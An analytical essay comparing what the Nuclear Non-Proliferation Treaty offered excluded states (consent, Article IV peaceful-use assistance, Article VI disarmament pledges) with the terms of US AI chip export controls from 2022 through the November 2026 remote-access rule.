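# What the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Offered Excluded States and AI Chip Controls Do Not

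## The two regimes and whom each excludes

Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The treaty opened for signature in 1968 and has been in force since 1970. It lets five states that already had the weapons keep them for the time being. In return for their promise, the other states get a share in civilian nuclear technology and a commitment to negotiate towards disarmament.

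United States controls on advanced AI chips are national rules, and newer than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since October 2022, US export regulations have required a licence to send the most powerful chips to certain countries, and later amendments added certain companies and uses. These chips supply most of the world's compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. A country that can neither buy them nor rent time on them must use weaker or scarcer substitutes.

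The NPT and AI chip controls both divide states into those that may hold a powerful technology freely and those that may not. Nearly every state accepted the NPT, which is unusual for such an openly unequal rule, so the treaty is an appealing precedent for people who hope restrictions on compute will last. How closely the precedent applies depends on what the excluded states received for promising not to acquire nuclear weapons, and on whether states excluded by chip controls receive anything similar today.

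### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The official text from the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, has eleven articles, four of which determine who may have what. Article IX divides the parties into two classes. A nuclear-weapon state is one that had "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China meet that test. Every other party is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Because the test depends on what a state had done before that date, no state can change class unless the treaty is amended.

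Article I bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to any recipient, and from helping or encouraging a non-nuclear-weapon state to get them. Article II bars the non-nuclear-weapon states from receiving nuclear weapons, making them or seeking help in making them. Both articles also cover all other nuclear explosive devices, so a government cannot avoid the ban by claiming that its device is for civilian work such as digging canals.

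Article III requires each non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards under an agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a body founded in 1957 that inspects civilian nuclear activity and helps states with peaceful uses. The state keeps accounts of its nuclear material, chiefly uranium and plutonium, and IAEA inspectors compare the accounts with what they find at reactors, fuel plants and storage sites. This is meant to detect any diversion of material from peaceful use to weapons. Safeguards cover all such material in the state's peaceful nuclear activities, including any it controls abroad. The treaty puts no equivalent duty on the nuclear-weapon states.

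The same article bars parties from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or produce it, to any non-nuclear-weapon state unless the material comes under safeguards. This is the part of the NPT that most resembles an export control, and its drafters limited it by requiring that safeguards not hamper the parties' economic or technological development.

According to UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, 191 states have joined the treaty, more than have ratified any other arms limitation agreement. Some joined late, including Algeria and Argentina, which both acceded in 1995, 25 years after the treaty took effect, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. The parties agreed that year to extend the treaty indefinitely.

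India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty. India first tested a nuclear device in 1974 and Pakistan in 1998, both after the cut-off date. Most observers believe Israel has nuclear weapons, but it has never confirmed this. All three could join only as non-nuclear-weapon states, after giving up their arsenals. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006; the figure of 191 parties still includes it. Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked in February 2026, remains a party but may withdraw. Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) reports that the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council tied the decision to American conduct in an interview. On 23 November the foreign ministry said Iran had still not decided, according to Sputnik's *伊朗外交部：伊朗目前仍是《不扩散核武器条约》缔约国，尚未决定退出* (2026).

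### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, writes the chip controls. It can change them by publishing a new rule, without a vote in Congress and often without first asking for public comment. It has made major changes roughly once a year.

BIS released the first rule on 7 October 2022 and amended it a year later. The amendment, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), describes the first rule as covering advanced computing chips, the equipment for making them, and their use in supercomputers. In a statement about the amendment, BIS said both rounds aimed to restrict China's ability to buy and manufacture advanced chips.

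The October 2023 round also introduced licence requirements for two groups of countries in the Middle East and Central Asia, partly because American officials feared that chips sold there would end up in China, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025). From 17 November 2023, the round also required exporters to obtain a licence to supply any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company operates. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that this requirement stayed in force through later changes.

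The most ambitious version was BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025 in the last days of the Biden administration. It extended chip licensing to the whole world and added a control on the weights (the numbers that encode what a model has learned) of certain advanced AI models. It sorted countries into three tiers. A small set of close allies could import chips almost without restriction. Countries under an arms embargo, such as China and Russia, could not import them at all. All other countries fell into a large middle tier with quotas.

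The rule measured its quotas in Nvidia H100s, then a standard chip for AI data centres. A company in a middle-tier country could buy the equivalent of about 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. The country as a whole could receive up to 50,000 between 2025 and 2027, or 100,000 if its government signed an agreement with Washington. Cloud providers that won trusted status could exceed the caps, but could place no more than 7 percent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country. The Carnegie Endowment thought the caps left room for much ordinary commerce, since most data centres held far fewer than 50,000 such chips. It was more critical of how the rule sorted countries into tiers. Israel, Poland, Portugal, Switzerland and India were all in the middle tier, and the rule described no way for a country to move up, which fed a perception that it would permanently exclude the Global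 South.

None of this was ever put into practice. In May 2025, after protests from industry and partner governments, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement. The older controls on China and on the countries added in 2023 stayed in force, and most middle-tier countries went back to buying chips without a licence.

The next substantial change loosened the controls on China, their main target. Until January 2026, BIS reviewed applications to sell advanced chips to China under a presumption of denial, meaning that officials expected to refuse. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200 and chips of similar or lower power. To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000, where TPP is the number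 of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order. Shipments of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export.

The concession applies only to users inside China and Macau. Exports to buyers in Russia or Iran still face a presumption of denial and so, somewhat oddly, do exports to a Chinese company's data centre in a third country. H200 licences for China were still in place in early December 2026; Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) treats withdrawing them as one part of a possible tougher policy.

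The current framework dates from 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to BIS's press release (2026). Its most novel part concerns rented computing power. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS had held since 2009, and repeated in 2014, that giving a foreign customer access to a computer over a network was not an export. A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips that it could not import, for instance in Malaysia.

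The November 2026 rule requires a licence to ship chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. "Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, roughly that of several hundred H200s. The threshold also applies to linked data centres, so operators cannot avoid it by splitting the work between sites. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement also covers later changes of use, so a centre that takes on a large Chinese customer after its chips arrive needs a licence at that point. Centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get one. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show their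 users.

The same rule restored the licence requirements for the countries added in 2023 and imposed new ones on Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. BIS cites the risk of diversion, the onward movement of chips to a buyer who could not have imported them directly. The rule's summary describes the five as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a later passage calls the risk "unacceptable". The Secretary of Commerce may add further countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower standing in the export control system.

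Chips going to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided the exporter reports the transaction. So an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Johor without a licence, while a Malaysian company building next door has to apply for one. The rule also formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide reach of an older provision that applies US licensing to chips made abroad with American technology, so these national rules bind factories and buyers that have never dealt with an American exporter.

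### What exclusion means for chips

The NPT excludes all non-nuclear-weapon states, from Germany to Fiji, in the same way, by barring them from having nuclear weapons. Under AI chip controls, exclusion can mean at least three different situations, and arguments about fairness go wrong when people switch between them.

Arms-embargoed countries face the strictest controls, and China matters most among them. The United States has developed the controls largely to keep compute from Chinese companies, extending them to other countries as routes to China came to light. Chinese companies have still obtained compute by smuggling chips and renting them abroad, and since January 2026 they have been able to buy some under licence. Rhodium Group estimates that, on present trends, installed compute in the United States in 2027 would be about six times the total available to Chinese firms. It would be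 about twelve times that total if Washington ended the H200 licences and strictly enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access. These projections give an idea of how much China's exclusion depends on enforcement.

Diversion-risk countries are in a milder and more ambiguous position. They include the five that BIS named in November 2026 and the Gulf and Central Asian states that have needed licences since 2023. Washington does not object to these countries having AI, but it is concerned about where the chips might go next. Companies there may still buy chips if BIS approves, and American firms may build in the five newly named countries without its approval. Such a country loses the freedom to own large amounts of compute without a foreign agency's consent.

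The suspicion has some basis. In late November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers, on its Entity List of restricted foreign parties, along with six other Southeast Asian entities. But the category has no clear limit. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment predicted that controls on Southeast Asia would push smuggling elsewhere, perhaps to India or Latin America, and lead to more controls. Brazil's appearance among the five fits that prediction, and a country that needs no licence today cannot be sure it won't need one next year.

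The United States does not bar poor countries from buying advanced chips. A company in Kenya or Peru can legally import as many as it can pay for, so long as it is not Chinese-owned and does not pass them on. But each chip costs tens of thousands of dollars, and a data centre needs thousands of them and a dependable electricity supply. Lifting every export control would do little for these countries, because their exclusion results from the distribution of wealth more than from any rule.

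### Three claimed contrasts

The argument that the NPT offered excluded states something that chip controls do not rests on three claims. First, states chose to join the NPT, take part in its conferences and may leave on three months' notice, whereas the US government decides which countries the chip controls cover. Second, Article IV of the treaty directs parties to share equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful nuclear uses, with particular regard to developing countries, while the chip controls oblige nobody to supply compute. Third, the nuclear-weapon states, like all other parties, undertake in Article VI to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament, and the United States has made no comparable promise in its chip rules to limit its own AI. Each claim needs to be checked against practice under both regimes, since the treaty may have delivered less than its text promised,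 and excluded states may be getting more from suppliers than the export rules require.

Each claim also matters to a different set of countries. Membership matters to China and to diversion-risk countries, because those are the states that a foreign rule constrains. Assistance matters most to diversion-risk countries and to those short of money. China wants chips too, but it also competes with the United States to sell AI technology to others. A promise of restraint would matter most to China, the excluded state with the best prospect of rivalling the United States in advanced AI, though countries in Southeast Asia or the Gulf may also care what their neighbours are building.

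Whether compute is harder to give up than a weapon matters for both China and the diversion-risk countries. The comparison with nuclear export controls also applies to both, since supplier groups, in which exporting states agree on what to sell and to whom, also restricted sales without the buyers' consent. Protest and evasion come from these two groups, and also from states such as India that the AI Diffusion Rule would have capped and that now face no licence requirement of their own. Lasting acquiescence, meaning compliance without active resistance whether or not a state thinks the rule fair, is more realistic for Malaysia or Brazil than for China. Proposals to add the terms that chip controls lack have most to offer diversion-risk countries, which might accept tighter supervision in return for secure supply, and countries that need help to buy compute.

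## Joining a treaty versus being covered by another country's rule

Every non-nuclear-weapon state in the NPT joined when its own government ratified the treaty or later acceded to it. A country comes under the chip controls when US officials put it on a list, and its own government takes no part in the procedure. How much this difference matters depends on what states got for their consent to the treaty and how freely they gave it. Many gave it under pressure, which weakens the contrast.

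### What non-nuclear states won in Geneva

The idea of a bargain is older than the treaty. On 19 November 1965 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 2028, which called on the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, a negotiating body in Geneva, to draft a non-proliferation treaty based on five principles. The best known is that the treaty should embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. It should also have no loopholes, work in practice, lead towards nuclear disarmament and leave regions free to ban nuclear weapons from their own territory.

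The resolution welcomed a joint memorandum from the eight committee members outside both NATO and the Warsaw Pact: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). They had some leverage because the United States and the Soviet Union, the committee's co-chairs, wanted a treaty that most of the world would sign.

The principle about regional bans became Article VII almost word for word. Other gains took longer. The identical drafts that the two superpowers presented in August 1967 mentioned disarmament only in the preamble, set no end date for the treaty, and provided for a single review conference after five years. The article on peaceful uses recognised a right to nuclear energy and to exchanges of information, but did not require anyone to supply anything. Mexico proposed making both peaceful cooperation and disarmament negotiations binding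 obligations, and Italy objected to the unlimited duration.

By 1 July 1968, when the treaty opened for signature, the superpowers had made concessions on all of this. In the final text, published by UNODA, Article IV commits the parties to facilitate exchanges of equipment and materials as well as information. Article VI commits each party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline or numerical targets. India and several others had wanted more.

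The non-nuclear states also got two procedural concessions. Under Article VIII, a majority of parties can call further review conferences at five-year intervals to check that the aims in the preamble are being met. Those aims include eliminating existing nuclear stockpiles, so the nuclear-weapon states agreed to let the other parties examine their record. Article X limited the treaty's first term to 25 years, after which a conference would decide by majority whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods.

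Not every state thought the balance acceptable. According to the roll-call the IAEA printed with the treaty, Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it in the General Assembly in 1968, and 21 states abstained. The abstainers included Brazil, Burma and India, three of the eight countries behind the 1965 memorandum. Their reluctance carried no legal penalty, since the treaty bound only states that joined. India has never joined. The other twenty abstainers and all four opponents eventually did, some within a few years, but Brazil only in 1998 and Cuba in 2002. A state with doubts could see how the treaty worked before joining, whereas Malaysia and Thailand had no such opportunity before the November 2026 rule applied to them.

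### Changing the treaty and leaving it

Non-nuclear states had their best chance to renegotiate when the treaty's first 25 years ended. The parties could have extended it for a short period, or for a series of fixed periods, and used the prospect of another decision as leverage over the nuclear powers. Article X did not let a majority end the treaty outright.

The treaty's parties chose indefinite extension on 11 May 1995. The decision, which America's Best History reproduces, refers to two other decisions that the conference adopted with it. One strengthened the review process, and the other set out principles and objectives for non-proliferation and disarmament, including a treaty by 1996 to ban all nuclear tests. So the non-nuclear states again got written commitments in exchange for their agreement. The conference declared that a majority supported indefinite extension and took no vote,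 which spared doubtful governments from recording a position.

Whether this was a good trade is debatable. Review conferences still take place, but they cannot compel anyone to act, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. A state unhappy with the pace of disarmament can no longer wait for the treaty to come up for renewal.

The amendment process offers little more. Any party may propose an amendment, and if a third of the parties ask for it, the treaty's depositaries (the United States, Russia and Britain) must call a conference. Approval requires a majority of all parties, including every nuclear-weapon state and every other party that sat on the IAEA's Board of Governors when the proposal went out. The amendment takes effect only after a majority of the parties, again including all of those states, ratify it.

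Any one of the five nuclear-weapon states can therefore block an attempt to abolish their special status, and the parties have never amended the treaty. But the amendment rule also protects weaker states, because an amendment binds only the states that ratify it. The nuclear powers cannot use a friendly majority to impose a new duty on Brazil or Indonesia.

A party can also leave if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must then give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice, with a statement of those events.

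In practice, leaving the treaty can have serious consequences. North Korea, the only state to have announced its withdrawal, first did so in 1993 and suspended the decision a day before it would have taken effect. It revived the withdrawal in 2003, claiming that one more day's notice was enough. The Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006 and added to them after later tests. Even so, the right to withdraw has some value to a state that doesn't use it, because other governments have to take into account that the state might leave, as they have with Iran this year.

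### How an American rule reaches a foreign sale

Suppose a Malaysian company orders servers containing advanced Nvidia chips for a data centre in Johor. A factory in Taiwan made the chips, another Asian company assembled the servers, and the shipment will not pass through the United States. BIS can still regulate the sale under the foreign direct product rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extend US export law to certain goods made abroad. The law covers a chip if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software. It also covers a chip if the plant that made it, or a "major component" of the plant, is a product of such technology. A major component is any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment, and it can come from any country. The leading chip factories all depend on equipment made with such technology, so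 the rules cover nearly all advanced AI chips.

The chip must also be on the control list and be going to a destination the rule covers. In late 2024 the covered destinations were certain groups of countries, plus companies anywhere with headquarters in Macau or an arms-embargoed country. By April 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security had a version in force that covered chips "destined to any location worldwide". The November 2026 rule did not change this wording.

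Whether a covered sale needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Sales to the Malaysian company have needed one since 19 November, but a sale of the same servers to an ordinary French data centre with no significant Chinese customers does not. The seller applies to BIS, which can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. Malaysia's government has no formal role in the decision.

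The restrictions still apply after delivery. Morrison Foerster note that the licence requirement for later changes of use falls on whoever has the chips at the time, even if they had no part in the original sale. Building the chips into a foreign-made product doesn't avoid the remote-access control. American export law normally disregards US parts that make up only a small share of such a product's value, but this control has no such exemption.

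A company with no American factory, employees or exports can still face criminal charges in the United States for breaking the foreign direct product rule, according to *Export Controls Without Borders* (2026). Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

### Who can change the chip rules

BIS usually issues its chip controls as interim final rules, which take effect before the public has commented. The November 2026 rule went on public display on 16 November and took effect three days later, and BIS will accept comments until 19 January 2027. A foreign government can comment on the same footing as a company or a private citizen. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS acts, exempts the agency from the usual duty to consult the public first and from most court review.

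Even American companies have no guaranteed say in chip controls. In *SIA Comments on AI Diffusion IFR* (2025), the Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the Biden administration had prepared the AI Diffusion Rule "without formal industry consultation". The association lobbies for chipmakers and had every reason to object, but its complaint indicates that American industry was left out along with foreign governments.

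Outside protests did help stop that rule. The rule took legal effect on publication, but the Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days to comply and, shortly before the deadline, decided not to enforce it.

China has won a concession by a different route, through trade negotiations. On 30 September 2025 BIS published a rule extending its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. Six weeks later it suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). The suspension was part of a trade truce in which Beijing put off some of its own controls on rare earths, metals that manufacturers of electronics and weapons need. China, the main target of American controls, could negotiate over them because it had something Washington badly wanted. Thailand has much less to bargain with, and the rules give it no procedure to make up for that.

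A country cannot withdraw from a rule it never joined. Its companies could stop buying chips made with American technology, but they would have few alternatives. Even Chinese chips may not be one, because in May 2025 BIS warned that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in breach of US export controls and that anyone using them risked breaking American law.

### Controls that other governments helped to make

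The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Comments to BIS on October 2022 IFR* (2023) described the first chip controls as "unilateral (i.e., U.S.-only)". Controls on chipmaking machines soon became less unilateral. Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most important machines, and in 2023 both governments introduced their own licence requirements after long talks with the United States.

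Japanese and Dutch agreement matters because either government could withhold it. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025 that if Washington pushed its allies too hard, the two countries might refuse further restrictions or even roll back existing ones, which would let Chinese chipmakers catch up quickly. American officials could respond by applying the foreign direct product rule to Dutch and Japanese machines, but Carnegie considered broad use of the rule diplomatically and strategically risky.

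The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created new foreign direct product rules for chipmaking equipment, but exempted exports from Japan, the Netherlands and several other partners. In effect, a government with acceptable export controls of its own could keep its exporters from being subject to the American ones.

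The chip controls involve some consent, mainly from countries that supply the technology, such as Japan and the Netherlands. Neither is an excluded state, and both are more like members of a nuclear supplier group than the non-nuclear states that negotiated limits on themselves in Geneva. Countries that mainly buy chips have had to seek individual deals or, more recently, a place in Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on AI supply chains.

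### What consent adds when states are pressed to give it

The NPT's history makes it hard to describe joining as a free choice among equals. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* describes how the major powers pressed their allies after India's nuclear test in 1974. The United States renewed its security guarantees for allies that went without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions in the Warsaw Pact. The essay calls these arrangements "transactional" because a state had to forgo the bomb to get protection. An ally like West Germany, which ratified in 1975 after years of bitter domestic argument, could not have refused permanently without endangering the alliance it depended on for defence, and East Germany had even less choice.

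A sceptic could therefore say that the two regimes differ mostly in form, since powerful states decided who could have the technology in both cases and also obtained signatures in the nuclear case. The argument has some merit, because international law sets a low bar for consent. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state signed because of an unlawful threat or use of force. The conference that drafted the convention also condemned political and economic pressure, but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty. West Germany's ratification was fully valid, however reluctant it was.

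I think the sceptic's argument leaves out the later effects of signing. A state that joined under pressure got the same rights as one that joined willingly, the first of which was standing to complain.

Any party to the treaty can use a review conference to accuse the nuclear powers of breaking Article VI, and can also try suing them. In 2014 the Marshall Islands sued Britain at the International Court of Justice for failing to negotiate on disarmament. Britain had to answer the claim, but the Marshall Islands won no remedy. The judges split eight to eight, and the president's casting vote ended the case in 2016 on the ground that the two states had no legal dispute when the suit was filed.

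The chip rules contain no American obligation to other countries, so states under the controls have to base any complaint on some other agreement. China requested consultations at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, arguing that the controls broke trade rules. The United States replied that the WTO is not entitled to judge its national security measures.

Consent also made the terms more predictable. The text a government ratified in 1970 still binds it, although nuclear suppliers later added conditions outside the treaty. Companies under the chip controls cannot count on the terms staying the same. Data centre operators relied on BIS's earlier position that renting out computing power was not an export when they invested. Morrison Foerster note that the November 2026 rule makes "contestable assertions" about the legal status of data centres that had already served Chinese customers.

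But predictability has a drawback for excluded states. BIS gave up the AI Diffusion Rule's quotas after four months, while for 56 years non-nuclear-weapon states have been able to leave their category only by leaving the treaty. A country that expects its standing in Washington to improve might reasonably prefer a rule that officials can change quickly.

The recorded promise is probably the most valuable of the three things states gained by consenting under pressure. Article VI is vague, but the nuclear powers signed it, and other states can quote it back to them. The closest equivalent in the chip controls is a line in the press release for the November 2026 rule, where BIS says the United States is committed to promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes. That is a statement of policy, which this administration or the next can drop without breaking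 a promise to anyone.

Signing also had a drawback for the other members, because the nuclear powers could then hold them to the treaty's terms. When inspectors found undeclared nuclear work in Iran, other governments could accuse Tehran of breaking an agreement. They could not accuse India of violating the NPT with its 1974 test, because India had never joined. The chip rules leave foreign governments in a position similar to India's, because the rules impose duties on companies but not on the states where those companies operate. If Indonesia does little to stop chips from moving on to China, it does not breach the American rule, and Washington's recourse is to threaten it with the penalties that BIS has listed for such countries.

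## Help with peaceful nuclear technology under Article IV

In the Geneva negotiations, the non-nuclear-weapon states turned Article IV from a mere recognition of peaceful nuclear energy into a duty on other parties to help with it. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries, still calls peaceful cooperation part of the treaty's "grand bargain" in its *Statement by the Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026). Poor countries have received modest technical aid under this duty. Industrial countries gained more from Article IV because it let them renounce nuclear weapons without giving up a nuclear industry.

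### What the article promises

The first of Article IV's two paragraphs says that nothing in the treaty affects the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination and "in conformity with Articles I and II". Those articles ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons, so a reactor programme that serves as cover for a bomb loses Article IV's protection.

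Mark Goodman, who spent 30 years on nuclear policy at the US State Department, stresses that the treaty recognises an existing right to peaceful nuclear energy. In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy* (2026), he treats it as one case of a state's general freedom to use its own resources. India, which has not joined the treaty, has the same freedom.

The second paragraph of Article IV commits all parties to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help develop those uses further, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states and with consideration for developing regions. The paragraph sets no amounts or deadlines and names no technology that anyone must supply.

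According to Goodman, the vagueness of Article IV was deliberate. Several countries proposed amendments that would have spelled out a right to fuel technology and an obligation to supply fuel, but the negotiators adopted none of them. The United States also told the other delegations that the duty under Article IV would not override its export controls or intellectual property law, and not compel anyone to sell.

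Goodman regards such American statements as authoritative because the United States and the Soviet Union drafted the text together. Other parties have some reason to disagree, since under the usual rules of interpretation a treaty's wording comes first, and the negotiating record mainly serves to confirm a reading or settle an ambiguity. But "fullest possible" is ambiguous, and a country that wanted a guaranteed supply would struggle to find one in the text.

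### The dispute over enrichment and reprocessing

The longest-running argument about Article IV concerns two ways of making nuclear fuel. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from 0.7 percent in natural uranium to between 3 and 5 percent for most power reactors. The same kind of equipment can raise it to about 90 percent, the usual level for weapons. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from spent reactor fuel, and the plutonium can be used in new fuel or in a bomb. A country that has mastered either technique is much closer to a weapon than one that buys its fuel abroad.

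The NPT does not mention enrichment or reprocessing. At the 2026 Review Conference, according to the United Nations' *Main Committee III* (2026), Britain said the treaty confers no "standalone right" to either. The Non-Aligned Movement claimed a sovereign right to the full national fuel cycle, which covers every stage from uranium to spent fuel. Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna had made the same claim before the conference in *The Priorities for 2026 NPT Review Conference (4)* (2026).

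Much of this dispute comes from using "right" to mean both being allowed to enrich uranium and being entitled to buy the technology from other countries. A state may enrich uranium if it does so peacefully and under inspection, as American negotiators said in the 1960s and the Johnson administration repeated to the Senate in 1968. Germany, the Netherlands, Japan and Brazil all do so as non-nuclear-weapon states. But no country is obliged to sell another the technology, and exporters have long refused to sell it to most buyers.

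Iran correctly told the conference that the treaty sets no numerical ceiling on enrichment, so enriching to 60 percent is not prohibited in itself. But almost no civilian reactor needs such material, and a state that has reached 60 percent has already done most of the enrichment work needed to reach 90 percent. The presumption that a programme is peaceful also depends on the state declaring all its nuclear activities. The IAEA confirmed in 2003 that Iran had pursued undeclared nuclear activities, and in 2005 its board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Goodman concludes that cases like this depend on Articles I to III and very little on Article IV.

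### One project, from request to delivery

Most help under Article IV that doesn't involve a sale goes through the IAEA's technical cooperation programme. For example, the programme worked against the tsetse fly in Zanzibar. The fly carries a parasite that sickens and kills cattle, and it had long held back farming on Unguja, the main island.

A technical cooperation project starts with a request from a government, in this case Tanzania's. The government and IAEA staff then design the project, the agency appraises it, and the Board of Governors approves it as part of a programme that now runs in two-year cycles. The process is slow, and the IAEA has already asked governments to begin preparing projects for 2028 and 2029.

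The agency pays for core projects from its Technical Cooperation Fund. Other approved projects go on a list known as "footnote-a" and have to wait for a donor. The Zanzibar work drew on the fund, Tanzania's own resources and contributions from several other governments.

The IAEA supplied equipment, specialists and training for an insect-breeding centre at Tanga, on the Tanzanian mainland. Workers there bred tsetse flies and sterilised the males with radiation. Farmers and officials on Unguja had already reduced the number of wild flies with insecticide. From 1994, light aircraft released more than eight million sterile males over the island. A female tsetse usually mates only once, so one that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. Trappers caught the last wild fly in 1996, and releases continued through the following year as a precaution.

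Unguja was a favourable site because flies from elsewhere could not easily recolonise an island. Mainland projects have gone more slowly. The assistance to Tanzania was useful to its farmers but practically useless for making a bomb, and the same is true of most IAEA assistance.

### How much help, and who pays for it

The IAEA's annual spending on technical assistance rose from $2.5 million in 1968 to $156 million in 2024, according to Goodman. The increase is about 50 percent larger than growth in prices, population and IAEA membership would explain. The programme reaches roughly 150 countries and territories, an average of about $1 million each per year.

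The largest fields of spending in 2025 were health and nutrition, food and agriculture, and safety and security, according to the EU's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* (2026). Health projects include radiotherapy for cancer, the subject of the IAEA's Rays of Hope initiative. Low- and middle-income countries have 70 percent of the world's cancer deaths, and many have few radiotherapy machines or none. Water projects use isotopes to trace where groundwater comes from and how fast it refills. The agency's help with electricity is mostly in planning, regulation and training for governments, because its budget is far too small to pay for a reactor.

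Countries that want reactors still have to pay for them under Article IV. Most nuclear cooperation takes place through agreements between governments and contracts between companies. Nuclear power has spread this way from six countries in 1968 to more than 30. Bangladesh, one of the poorest of these countries, ordered its plant at Rooppur from Russia, largely on credit. Article IV may have made such sales easier to defend politically.

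The assistance that does come free depends on donors' goodwill. Every IAEA member must contribute to the regular budget, which covers safeguards inspections, but contributions to the Technical Cooperation Fund are voluntary. The agency sets a yearly target for the fund and calculates each member's share. The target for 2024 was €96 million, and according to the IAEA, 111 of its 177 members paid their share in full, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The number of non-payers is a poor measure of the missing money, since rich countries' shares are far larger than poor countries', but it does show how weak the obligation is. Global Affairs Canada's *Grants and Contributions* register lists the country's 2026 payment as a "voluntary assessed contribution", which is accurate because the IAEA calculates the share but members choose whether to pay it.

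Some donors give more than their share. The EU and its member states contributed over €26 million in 2025, including money given outside the fund. At the 2010 Review Conference, the United States and Japan helped launch the Peaceful Uses Initiative, which collects extra donations for IAEA projects and has since attracted other donors. The conference gave rich countries an opportunity to show that they were still keeping their side of the bargain.

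It is hard to say how much of this aid the NPT itself produced. The IAEA is older than the treaty and helps members that never joined it, including Pakistan. India has not joined the treaty either, but its ambassador delivered the June statement to the IAEA board by G-77 and China (2026), a coalition of developing countries, which said nuclear power remained an important option for countries with growing energy needs. Goodman credits the treaty with part of the growth in assistance, because donors gave extra money to projects in NPT countries. That is plausible, but a country could have had much of the same help by joining the IAEA alone.

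### A reserve of fuel in Kazakhstan

A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad may find that its supplier stops selling for political reasons. Under the Shah, Iran invested in Eurodif, a French-based enrichment company, but after the 1979 revolution it never received the enriched uranium it expected. Iranian officials have used this for decades to justify enriching uranium at home.

Governments that want fewer enrichment plants have tried to remove the justification for building them. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed reliable access to fuel for countries that renounced enrichment and reprocessing. Some governments suspected that the proposal was an attempt to take away the right to enrich and reprocess, which the treaty had left them.

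The IAEA's response required no such renunciation. In 2010 its board approved a bank of low-enriched uranium, which the agency would own and sell to members whose normal supply failed. Kazakhstan, which had given up the Soviet weapons on its territory in the 1990s, offered to host the bank at a metallurgical plant in Oskemen. The bank received its first uranium in 2019 and can hold up to 90 tonnes, about enough to fill the core of one large power reactor. Donors contributed around $150 million, including $50 million from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit backed by the investor Warren Buffett.

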